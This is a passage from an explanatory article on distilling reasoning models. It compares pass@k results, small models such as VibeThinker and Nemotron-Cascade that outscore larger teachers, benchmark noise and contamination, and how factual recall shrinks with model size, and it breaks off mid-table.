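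After on-policy distillation from this teacher, the students got 79.1% of branching calculations right on the first attempt, averaged over four models, and solved 88.1% at least once in 32 attempts. The shapes of these calculations were new to both teacher and student. Students distilled from an unchanged copy of themselves got 0.7% on the first attempt. If knowledge means facts, this result contradicts Kim and colleagues, because the students learned no new facts but became able to solve problems they had almost always failed. But new tables hardly transferred under the usual reverse KL loss.

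Competition mathematics is very different from digit tables, and distillation helped less there. In the same paper, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 201 recent competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%. That score allows only one attempt per problem, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to solve problems it couldn't have solved before with repeated attempts.

### Evidence from other students

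In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) drew 256 answers to each question from base models, RLVR models and DeepSeek's distilled models at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, then grouped similar answers together. Distillation increased the number of different correct solutions but left many wrong ones. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of different wrong solutions, but also reduced the number of correct ones. This fits Yue and colleagues' results, although the answers were grouped by shared strings of characters, so the same method in different words may count as two solutions.

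On-policy distillation has a more mixed record. Ge and colleagues tested eight teacher-student pairs with up to 1,024 attempts per question. Pass@1 rose in all eight. At the largest number of attempts, three of the four mathematics students scored 2.5, 4.0 and 7.9 points lower than before distillation, and the fourth scored 4.3 points higher. Both programming students improved, by 7.2 and 17.8 points, and so did both students trained on factual questions. In one case, pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose by 7.8 points while pass@1,024 fell by 16.7 points, or five questions.

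A stronger teacher doesn't rule out such losses. Ge and colleagues construct a case in which the teacher is better on every problem and a small step of on-policy training still lowers the student's pass@1,024. Training adjusts parameters that all problems share, so improving on one problem can make the student worse at another. Some of the loss in mathematics may also come from fewer lucky guesses, since guessing alone can solve many AIME problems in 1,024 attempts. Guessing a working program is nearly impossible, and none of the programming tests showed a reversal.

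*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled Qwen3-8B into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. In all 27 combinations of training method, student size and test, the distilled student's single-attempt score was below its pass@k score before distillation, which is the share of questions it solved at least once in k attempts (here 32 or 48). The paper calls this a ceiling, but because it compares one attempt with many, the result could hold even if distillation had let the student solve new problems. Comparing pass@k before and after distillation is more informative. Averaged over three mathematics tests, most pass@k scores changed by about 10 points or less. The clearest exception was on the 2026 AIME, where the 4-billion-parameter student solved 12 of the 30 questions at least once before distillation and 21 after.

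In one set of runs, the two smaller students lost more problems than they gained, partly because they stopped finishing their answers. In many cases they reached the correct value early but kept writing until they ran out of tokens. A fall in pass@k can therefore mean that a student finds the correct answer but no longer finishes its response.

These results probably differ from those for DeepSeek's students partly because of the distillation method, since SFT on a teacher's traces can introduce steps that on-policy training rarely reaches. But DeepSeek's students also had far more training data, and on-policy results vary. Tang and Yang cite Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, where on-policy distillation raised pass@64 in mathematics but reinforcement learning from the same starting point did not.

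### The student's limit and the field's limit

These experiments compare a student with the base model it started from. A model counts as solving a test question if it answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Distillation has extended the student's own limit if the student solves a question that the base model does not. It has extended the field's limit only if the student solves a question that no other existing model, including the teacher, solves.

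There is fairly good evidence that distillation can let a student solve problems it could not solve before, at least with SFT on large sets of traces. There is no comparable evidence here that it lets a student solve problems no earlier model could. Kim and colleagues report that QwQ-32B solved 23 of the 2025 AIME questions in 64 attempts, while DeepSeek's smallest student solved 21 in 256. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the teacher solved 95.5% of the problems at least once when it reasoned at length, and the best student reached 88.3%.

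A student that solves fewer questions in total than its teacher could still solve one that the teacher never does, because its base model learned from different text. To show this, researchers would have to publish question-by-question results for both models and give the teacher at least as many attempts as the student. Filtering out traces with wrong answers makes such a result less likely, because the training set then contains only reasoning problems that the teacher has solved. The student would have to generalise beyond those problems to solve any that the teacher can't.

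## Small models that outscored their teachers

A student can outscore its teacher without solving any problem the teacher can't. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 scores 79.8% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per question, 86.7% by majority vote, and 90.0% when one correct answer in 64 attempts is enough. A student that reliably solved every problem R1 solves at least once in 64 attempts would score about ten points higher than R1 with one attempt per question.

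Since early 2025, several groups have announced small models that beat much larger ones in mathematics or programming. The groups trained all of these models with SFT on a stronger model's traces, then with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The larger model was often not the one that generated the traces, and it was never the best model available at the time.

### How a student can pass its teacher

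Take three invented problems. The teacher attempts each one sixteen times, and the developer keeps only the correct traces.

| | Teacher's success rate | Traces kept | Best a student can do by copying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 90% | about 14 | 100% |
| Problem B | 25% | about 4 | 100% |
| Problem C | 0% | 0 | nothing to copy |
| Average | 38% | | 67% |

A student that learned the kept traces perfectly would average 67%, well above its teacher's average. But the teacher also reaches 67% if it gets enough attempts. The student might still solve C by combining what it learned from A and B with something from its pre-training, but nothing in the training set trains it to do so.

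Reinforcement learning can provide that push. If the student solves C in 2% of its attempts, a group of sixteen attempts includes at least one success about 28% of the time, and ten such groups together include one about 96% of the time. Under GRPO's formula, a lone success among sixteen attempts has an advantage of 3.87 and each failure has −0.26, so training strongly favours the rare solution. Checking an attempt requires only the final answer to C, which the people who set the problem can supply, so the teacher doesn't have to find it.

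Reinforcement learning also has a limit, because a student that never solves C produces no correct answers to reinforce. The method depends on what the student sometimes gets right, not on what the teacher does, and researchers disagree about whether it ever enables the student to solve problems it never could before.

### Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's smallest student

In February 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepScaleR. They started with DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, which had learned from traces produced by the partly trained version of R1, and then applied RLVR with about 40,000 competition problems, including AIME questions from 1984 to 2023.

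Long answers make this kind of training expensive. The group estimates that repeating DeepSeek's recipe, with about 8,000 steps and an answer limit of at least 32,000 tokens, would take at least 70,000 hours on A100 processors even for a model this small. The group instead started with a lower limit, then raised it to 16,000 tokens at step 1,040 and to 24,000 at step 1,520. The run took 3,800 processor-hours and cost about $4,500. The model's AIME score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, and its MATH-500 score from 82.8% to 87.8%.

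Luo and colleagues compare DeepScaleR's 43.1% with o1-preview's 40.0%, a lead of about one question. *ReTool* lists o1-preview at 44.6%, which would reverse the order. The traces came from a different model, which scored 74.0%, so DeepScaleR scored far below its teacher.

DeepScaleR did improve on its starting model, but by less than its developers reported. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 37.0% for DeepScaleR and 28.7% for the DeepSeek student it started from. They also tested several other models trained from the same student with reinforcement learning, and only DeepScaleR showed a robust gain across benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, its pass@1 rose by 9.0 points but its pass@10 by only 0.2, so most of the gain was in reliability. On the 2025 exam, pass@1 rose by 4.4 points and pass@10 by 2.2.

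The limit on answer length can considerably affect such runs. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model got worse when training first limited its answers to 8,000 tokens, and it took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. After the limit rose to 16,000, its AIME score went from 55% to 62% within 500 steps and then levelled off.

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) also started from DeepSeek's smallest student. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 48.1% on the 2024 AIME and 33.3% on the 2025 exam, compared with 43.1% and 31.5% for DeepScaleR. Longer training helped, but the student still scored far below its teacher, R1, which reached 79.8% and 70.0%.

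### A 1.5-billion-parameter model ahead of R1

Xu, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo got much further with VibeThinker-1.5B in November 2025. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which DeepSeek also used as the base for its smallest student. HMMT in the table is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Test | Base model (%) | VibeThinker-1.5B (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
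|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.6 | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek's student had reached only 28.9% on the 2024 AIME from the same base model, so something other than the number of parameters limited its score.

The researchers trained for variety first and accuracy second, because a model that finds many different solutions gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. During SFT, they saved copies of the model at intervals and tested each copy's pass@k in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. They then took the copy with the highest pass@k in each field and averaged the parameters of those four copies.

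The reinforcement learning then concentrated on problems that the model solved about half the time. If p is the share of correct attempts at a problem, the method multiplies every GRPO advantage for that problem by a weight:

D(p) = p · log(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / 0.5)

weight = exp(−λ · D(p))

The constant λ sets how sharply the weight falls as the solve rate p moves away from 0.5. With λ = 1, a problem the model solves half the time has a weight of 1, one it solves 10% of the time has a weight of 0.69, and the weight approaches 0.5 as p nears 0 or 1. The model trained first on mathematics, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and then 32,000, and finally on programming.

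It's unclear how much each of these steps contributed. The paper gives scores for the base model and the finished model but not for the model between SFT and reinforcement learning, and it doesn't include a comparison run with ordinary GRPO. It also doesn't name the model that generated the traces, and describes most of the training data only as coming from public datasets. R1 may have been one of the teachers, since many public datasets contain its traces, but the paper doesn't establish that VibeThinker outscored its teacher. A stronger teacher than DeepSeek had in January could also explain part of the jump from 28.9% to 80.3%.

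SFT and reinforcement learning together took 3,900 hours on H800 processors and cost about $7,800. Xu, Zhou and colleagues compare this with $294,000 for R1. Their figure excludes the cost of generating the public traces, while R1's includes the cost of the reinforcement learning that first produced long traces at DeepSeek.

Xu, Liu and colleagues published the successor, *VibeThinker-3B*, in June 2026. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised in programming, and again didn't name the models that wrote the traces, calling them "strong teacher models". For newly written questions with no official answer, they sampled the teachers several times and treated the most common answer as correct. This makes the training data more accurate than single attempts by a teacher, much as voting raises R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%, but it can't correct a mistake that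 the teachers make most of the time.

A tight limit on answer length had helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it hurt the larger one. Xu, Liu and colleagues suspect that the larger model's traces were already good and that cutting them short taught it to stop too early, so they allowed 64,000 tokens from the start. A later stage gave shorter correct answers a higher reward. For example, two correct answers of 10,000 and 20,000 tokens would get 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1 each, while wrong answers would still get 0.

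VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, against 91.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a lead of less than one question. The paper also reports a score of 97.1% using a procedure that requires far more computation. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, picks out five key claims in each and tries to refute them. Each solution's weight in the final vote is the fifth power of the share of its claims that survive, so one refuted claim cuts its weight to about a third. The other models in the comparison did not use this procedure.

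### Passing the model that wrote the traces

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade is the clearest case of a student outscoring its teacher. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes training Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on traces from DeepSeek's R1 and then from R1-0528, a stronger version released in May 2025. The two teachers generated about 4.6 million responses to mathematics problems and 2.8 million to programming problems, averaging roughly eight to eighteen per problem.

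Five stages of reinforcement learning followed. The first was about 800 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, scores each answer. The second stage, also about 800 steps, trained the model to follow precise instructions. The last three covered mathematics, then contest programming, then software repair.

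| 14-billion-parameter model after | LiveCodeBench v5 (%) | LiveCodeBench v6 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.1 | 63.1 | 81.1 |
| RLHF | 75.2 | 72.3 | 81.8 |
| All five stages | 77.5 | 74.6 | 83.3 |
| R1-0528 (teacher) | 74.8 | 73.3 | 87.5 |

Imitation alone left the student about nine or ten points behind its teacher in programming. Reinforcement learning then took it past the teacher. Most of the improvement came from RLHF, which contributed 9.2 of the 11.5 points gained on LiveCodeBench v6 and was enough to overtake R1-0528 on v5. The RLHF prompts included no mathematics or contest programming, so, unlike in the three-problem example, no checker was supplying answers that the teacher lacked.

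Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute this gain to shorter and less repetitive answers, which leave the model more room to reason within its 64,000-token limit. The student had probably already learned much of the necessary skill from R1-0528 but lost points because its answers were long and repetitive, as has happened with other distilled students. Making a student's answers more concise can evidently raise its score as much as teaching it to solve new problems.

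The student's final lead in coding is small but consistent. Its 1.3-point lead on LiveCodeBench v6 amounts to about six of the 454 problems. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder collection, it scored 68.9% on the easy problems and 10.5% on the medium ones, while its teacher, R1-0528, scored 63.9% and 7.0%. The teacher still scored higher in mathematics.

The second version, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026), matched its programming teacher but did not outscore it. The model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generated its programming traces, and versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 generated most of the mathematical ones. The reinforcement learning stages were much shorter than in the first version, with about 180 steps for instructions and 30 for RLHF. The researchers also used on-policy distillation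 from earlier versions of the same model to recover skills that had weakened.

The programming stage excluded every problem that the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, had solved in all eight attempts. This left 3,500 problems that the teacher solved inconsistently or never, where checking the student's answers can add the most to what it learns by imitation. The student scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench v6 and the teacher 87.0%, and both had a Codeforces rating of 2320. On the medium problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, however, the student scored 27.6% and the teacher 31.1%. Letting the student run Python raised its score to 36.8%, but the teacher's score was measured without that tool.

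The same model earned gold-medal scores at both the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of the six problems, and that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. According to Yang, Liu and colleagues, only one earlier open-weight model had reached gold in both. That was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had written many of the newer model's training traces. The results took a great deal of computation, since the model wrote, checked and revised many proofs for each mathematics problem and could generate up to 2,000 candidate programs for each part of a programming problem.

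### How far to trust the mathematics scores

On a test as short as the AIME, a model's score changes a lot from run to run. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models twenty times each with different random seeds, which determine the tokens a model samples. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 percentage points. Changing the temperature could move a score by up to 15 points, and switching hardware moved one model's score by 8. Another group had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's smallest student, but those gains disappeared in the retest.

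VibeThinker-1.5B's scores are averages over 64 runs, which removes most of the sampling noise. If single runs vary by 5 points, the average of 64 varies by about 0.6. The half-point lead over R1 on the 2024 AIME is still too small to distinguish from noise, but the leads of 4.4 points on the 2025 AIME and 8.7 on HMMT are too large to come from sampling alone. R1 might still do better on a different set of thirty questions, and extra runs don't reduce that uncertainty. In DeepSeek's own test, R1 also scored 75% on one of the two 2025 AIME papers, slightly above VibeThinker's score for the whole exam.

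The more serious doubt is that these models may have memorised answers. DeepScaleR, ProRL and both VibeThinker models all descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that some studies had improved Qwen2.5 models' scores with random or even incorrect rewards, mostly on MATH-500, the AIME and a related contest, and that the effect rarely appeared in Meta's Llama models. Its explanation is that Qwen2.5 had probably seen many of the test questions during pre-training. Reinforcement learning might then help a model recall answers that it appears to work out.

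Xu, Zhou and colleagues reply that Alibaba released their base model in September 2024, before the 2025 AIME and HMMT took place. They add that the base model scored 0.0% on LiveCodeBench and that many other fine-tuned versions of it scored below 20% on the 2024 AIME, which would be odd if it had memorised the answers.

The argument from dates is strong for pre-training, but it doesn't cover the data for SFT and reinforcement learning, which the researchers could have collected after the exams. They removed examples that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but such filters miss paraphrases. Still, VibeThinker's score fell by 5.9 points between the 2024 and 2025 exams, while R1's fell by 9.8 according to the same figures. If VibeThinker had relied heavily on leaked 2024 questions, its score should have fallen further than R1's. DeepScaleR's score fell by 6.7 points in the retest, about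 as much as its starting model's.

Programming contests from spring 2026 give a cleaner test. Xu, Liu and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B the 32 problems from eight LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May, the last of them two weeks before they published. LeetCode is a website for practising programming, and its hidden tests decide whether a program is correct. The model attempted each problem four times and passed on 123 of the 128 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed on 122, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 111 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on all 128.

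Leaked questions are very unlikely to explain a result like that. The result is weaker evidence of how VibeThinker-3B ranks against the larger models, because most of the problems were easy for all the leading ones. Four of its five failures came in one contest, where seven other models also failed exactly four of sixteen attempts. Most likely, all eight failed every attempt at the same hard problem, while GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it every time.

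### The best models of the same date

Most of these announcements compare a new small model with an older large one. The next table adds the highest single-attempt score that the same group of papers lists for a model already available at the time.

| Small model | Test | Its score (%) | Model in the comparison (%) | Best model by then (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, February 2025 | AIME 2024 | 43.1 | o1-preview, 40.0 | DeepSeek-R1, 79.8 |
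| ProRL, May 2025 | AIME 2025 | 33.3 | its starting model, 22.7 | OpenAI o3, 88.9 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B, November 2025 | AIME 2025 | 74.4 | DeepSeek-R1, 70.0 | GPT-5, 94.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 14B, December 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | 74.6 | R1-0528, 73.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 90.7 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, March 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.2 | GPT-OSS-120B, 87.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 90.7 |
| VibeThinker-3B, June 2026 | AIME 2026 | 94.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 91.7 | GLM-5, 95.8 |

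None of the small models moved the capability frontier. R1 was ten months old when VibeThinker-1.5B passed it, and DeepSeek's own R1-0528 had already scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME. But the small models did greatly lower the cost of reaching a given score. In January 2025, it took R1, with 37 billion active parameters, to score about 80% on the 2024 AIME, and by November a model with 1.5 billion parameters could do the same.

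The gap in the last column nearly closes by June 2026, but mostly because the AIME had become too easy to separate strong models. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus scored 83.8%. On OJBench, a set of hard programming problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 38.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 58.8%. On the medium problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 27.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 59.6%. Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved none of the most recent hard problems, while GPT-5.2 solved 23.1%.

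### Outside mathematics and contest programming

On GPQA Diamond, the doctoral-level science test, every one of these small models trails the larger model that it beat or matched elsewhere.

| Small model | GPQA Diamond (%) | Larger model | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 46.7 | DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 14B | 69.6 | R1-0528 | 81.0 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 76.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 |
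| VibeThinker-3B | 70.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9 |

Reinforcement learning did little to close these gaps. It raised the score of Nemotron-Cascade's 14-billion-parameter model by 11.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6 but by only 1.3 on GPQA Diamond. VibeThinker-1.5B seems to be an exception, because Xu, Zhou and colleagues report that its GPQA Diamond score rose from 16.4% to 46.7%. But random guessing would score 25%, so the base model must often have failed to give an answer in a form that could be scored, and part of the rise came from learning to do so.

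The same problem affects the paper's figures for other small models. The paper lists DeepSeek's smallest student at 15.9%, DeepScaleR at 20.5% and ProRL at 41.8%. DeepSeek had measured 33.8% for its student, so ProRL's gain over that student on this test could be 26 points or only 8, depending on which score is used.

Small models' limits on science questions come partly from their size and partly from what developers choose to train them for. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, a general reasoning model not much larger than VibeThinker-3B, scored 76.2% on GPQA Diamond, six points higher than VibeThinker-3B, but only 84.0% on the 2026 AIME, ten points lower. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 3 billion active parameters, like Nemotron-Cascade 2, and leads it on GPQA Diamond by 84.2% to 76.1%. Yang, Liu and colleagues attribute Nemotron-Cascade 2's weakness there to pre-training that covered too little knowledge.

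The programming results are also narrow, because LiveCodeBench and Codeforces consist of short, self-contained contest problems. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must fix real faults in existing software, Nemotron-Cascade's 14-billion-parameter model scored 43.1%, while R1-0528, the teacher it had beaten on contest problems, scored 57.6%. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 50.2%, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached 69.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model must complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 21.1% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 40.5%.

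## How reasoning skill and factual knowledge survive in small models

The small models trailed larger ones on GPQA Diamond, but its science questions require both reasoning and stored facts, so the scores don't show which of the two a student lacks. Tests of factual recall alone separate them better. "Knowledge" here means only stored facts, whereas in the pass@k studies it could mean any ability the base model lacked.

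### Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters, in April 2025. Microsoft made it by training Phi-4, a general-purpose model, on reasoning traces from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, the training set has 1.4 million examples and 8.3 billion tokens, mostly in mathematics, science and programming, with some on safety.

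Microsoft looked for training prompts at the edge of Phi-4's ability. Where a prompt had no verified answer, it treated a stronger model's most common answer as correct and estimated the difficulty from how often a weaker model's answers matched it. Microsoft also favored prompts that need many steps of reasoning over those that mainly test factual recall, so the training set was not meant to teach many facts.

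SFT ran for about 16,000 steps and 16 billion tokens, roughly two passes through the data. A second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, then went through 90 steps of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems.

The next table compares the results with scores on Kitab, a test of factual memory that asks for lists, such as all the books Isabel Allende wrote between 2000 and 2010. Precision is the share of the listed books that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct books that the model lists. GPT-4o's first two scores come from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and all the other scores come from Microsoft.

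| Model | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Kitab precision (%) | Kitab recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 63.1 | 67.1 | 23.2 | 4.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 78.0 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| o3-mini (teacher) | 82.5 | 77.7 | 37.9 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 46.0 | 53.7 | 20.3 |

GPT-4o is far behind Phi-4-reasoning in mathematics and science but lists about four times as many of the right books. Before reasoning training, Phi-4 had a precision of 19.3% and a recall of 8.2%, so the training made its lists more accurate but less complete. Some of the drop in recall may be due to the model checking its answers and leaving out uncertain books, rather than to lost knowledge.

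The teacher, o3-mini, has even lower recall than its student, Phi-4-reasoning, so this pair can't show what happens when a teacher knows a lot and the student is too small to store it. OpenAI doesn't publish o3-mini's size, but Epoch AI notes that the company's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall.

### Why a procedure takes less room than facts

A model can store a reasoning procedure once and reuse it on thousands of problems, much as someone who has learned to add on paper can add any two numbers without memorising a table of sums. The procedures in reasoning traces include checking a result by putting it back into the equation, going back to the last sound step, and splitting a problem into cases.

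Facts allow much less reuse. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year an institution was founded. A model might use general knowledge to narrow it down to about 500 years, but identifying the right one still takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Knowing one founding year rarely helps with the next, so storing a million of them takes at least 9 million bits, however good the training method is. Tang and Yang's student models showed the same difference between skills and facts, learning a new way to combine digit tables but hardly any new tables.

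Li divides a model's parameters into those that hold facts, those that hold procedures and those that hold language skills. This is a simplification, because nobody can sort a real model's parameters that way, but changes in models over time support it. Li tested 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on about 1,300 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers' published scores for 30 models on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a given size.

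Nearly three years of better training made models of a given size much better at difficult science questions but did not measurably increase the number of facts they could state. The comparison may understate the growth in knowledge, because Li counts a refusal to answer as wrong and some newer models refuse far more often. Developers also watch GPQA Diamond closely, so part of the rise in scores may come from training aimed at that test.

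### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Because the values were random, they knew exactly how much information the values contained. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits, and the other attributes bring the total to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name.

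They trained models from scratch on these biographies and calculated, from how accurately each model reproduced them, the least information it must have stored. After enough training, the result was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. For a model the size of DeepSeek's smallest student and one the size of its largest, that gives:

1.5 billion parameters × 2 bits = 3 billion bits, or 375 megabytes

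70 billion parameters × 2 bits = 140 billion bits, or 17.5 gigabytes

The smaller model could hold the details of about 63 million invented people, and the larger one about 2.9 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The larger model has room for ten times that amount, and the smaller one for about a fifth.

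These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what real models achieve, because the models had nothing to learn except the biographies and saw each fact 1,000 times, usually in different wording. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Storing each trained parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits, a common way to fit a model on a laptop, cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

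Training text with no lasting facts reduced the capacity for useful facts the most. When it made up seven eighths of the training tokens and each useful fact appeared 100 times, that capacity fell by a factor of 20. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Most web text is much closer to the text with no lasting facts than to the useful text, so real models probably store rare facts far less well than the 2-bit figure suggests.

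According to Li, later work puts the ceiling higher, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The ratio between the two models is 47 with either figure, provided their training is comparable.

Reasoning traces are also a poor way to teach facts, because models need to see a fact many times to learn it. DeepSeek's students went through their examples two or three times, so a fact would have to appear in dozens of examples to be seen even 100 times. The 2023 imitation models, which copied ChatGPT's style without becoming more accurate on factual questions, had far less data.

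### How recall falls with size

Test scores rise much more slowly than model capacity. Even small models learn the facts that appear everywhere in their training text, and larger models use their extra capacity for increasingly rare facts. Li found that across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points of accuracy. By that rule, a 70-billion-parameter model should score about 27 points higher than a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with about 47 times the capacity.

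Li's choice of questions makes this slope look somewhat steeper than it might otherwise, because he tested candidate questions on six models of increasing size and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But studies with other questions show the same general pattern. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall rises steadily with the logarithm of size, across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Llama models did better than their size predicted and Qwen and Gemma models did worse, so training data matters too.

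The cleanest comparison comes from *Neurograf v1* (October 2026), which describes a family of Romanian-language models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens. Accuracy on a general-knowledge quiz rose by about 20 points for each tenfold increase in size. The smallest model was trained on 791 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 22, so the smallest wasn't short of training. Its quiz score reached 34–38% fairly early in training and stayed in that range, ending at 35.9%.

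OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on factual recall and reasoning for two models of the same family. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA asks about people. Neither model had web access for either test. The hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly, and declining to answer does not count as a wrong answer. The reasoning effort setting controls the length of the reasoning traces.

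| Test | GPT-OSS-120B (%) | GPT-OSS-20B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, low effort | 50.4 | 37.1 |
| AIME 2025, high effort | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, low effort | 67.1 | 56.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, high effort | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 78.2 | 91.4 |
| PersonQA, accuracy | 29.8 | 15.5 |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 49.1 | 53.2 |

At high effort, the smaller model almost matches the larger one on the AIME but answers only 40% as many SimpleQA questions correctly. It gives nearly fourteen wrong answers for every right one, compared with fewer than five for the larger model.

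At low effort, when traces are short, the smaller model is 13 points behind on AIME. At high effort it nearly catches up by writing more, averaging over 20,000 tokens per problem. On GPQA Diamond, longer traces help both models about equally, and the gap narrows only from 10.3 points to 8.6. Longer reasoning can make up for a weaker grasp of a procedure, but it can't produce a fact that the model never stored. Li compared 30 models with and without a reasoning mode and found that reasoning raised scores on factual questions by only 2.3 points on average, and not at all on the most obscure ones.

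Factual recall depends more on a model's total size than on how much of it is used for each token. Li found that total parameters predicted recall better than active ones across 41 models that use only some of their parameters per token. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token, while GPT-OSS-20B has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The larger model does only about 40% more computation per token, but its file takes up 61 gigabytes instead of 13. Storing more facts mainly takes more memory, which matters most to someone running a model on a laptop or phone.

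### Where mathematics also shrinks

Mathematical skill doesn't always survive so well in small models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for base models, before any reasoning training, on MATH and SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge.

| Qwen3 base model | MATH (%) | SuperGPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 32.4 | 15.0 |
| 1.7B | 43.5 | 20.9 |
| 4B | 54.1 | 28.4 |
| 8B | 60.8 | 31.6 |
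| 14B | 62.0 | 34.3 |

The smallest model keeps about 52% of the largest model's MATH score and 44% of its SuperGPQA score, so the two percentages are close. SuperGPQA also takes some reasoning, so it measures recall less directly than SimpleQA does.

Distilled models keep their mathematical reasoning as they get smaller, but only down to a certain size. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers models that also accept images, the 4-billion-parameter model scores 46.6% on the 2025 AIME and the 8-billion-parameter model scores 45.9%. The 4-billion model is 4 points behind on SuperGPQA, which depends more on factual knowledge. The 2-billion model scores only 22.2% on the AIME, less than half the score of either larger model.

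Reasoning skill therefore requires a model of some minimum size, and in this family the steep losses begin somewhere below 4 billion parameters. The threshold can be lower, since VibeThinker-1.5B did far better on the same exam. Factual knowledge, by contrast, shrinks with every cut in size.

### Search instead of memory

A small model may not need to remember facts it can look up. Microsoft's tests on Kitab give some support for this. When the prompt included retrieved text about the books, the precision of Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter student model, rose from 23.2% to 93.8%, and its recall rose from 4.9% to 74.8%. GPT-4o had done much better than Phi-4-reasoning from memory, but with retrieved text it reached only 84.7% precision and 69.2% recall.

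But this tests reading rather than searching, because the model didn't have to decide what to look for or which source to trust. OpenAI tested its two models with tools that the models ran themselves, having trained them to use tools including a web browser and a Python interpreter.

| Test, high effort | GPT-OSS-120B alone (%) | With tools (%) | GPT-OSS-20B alone (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
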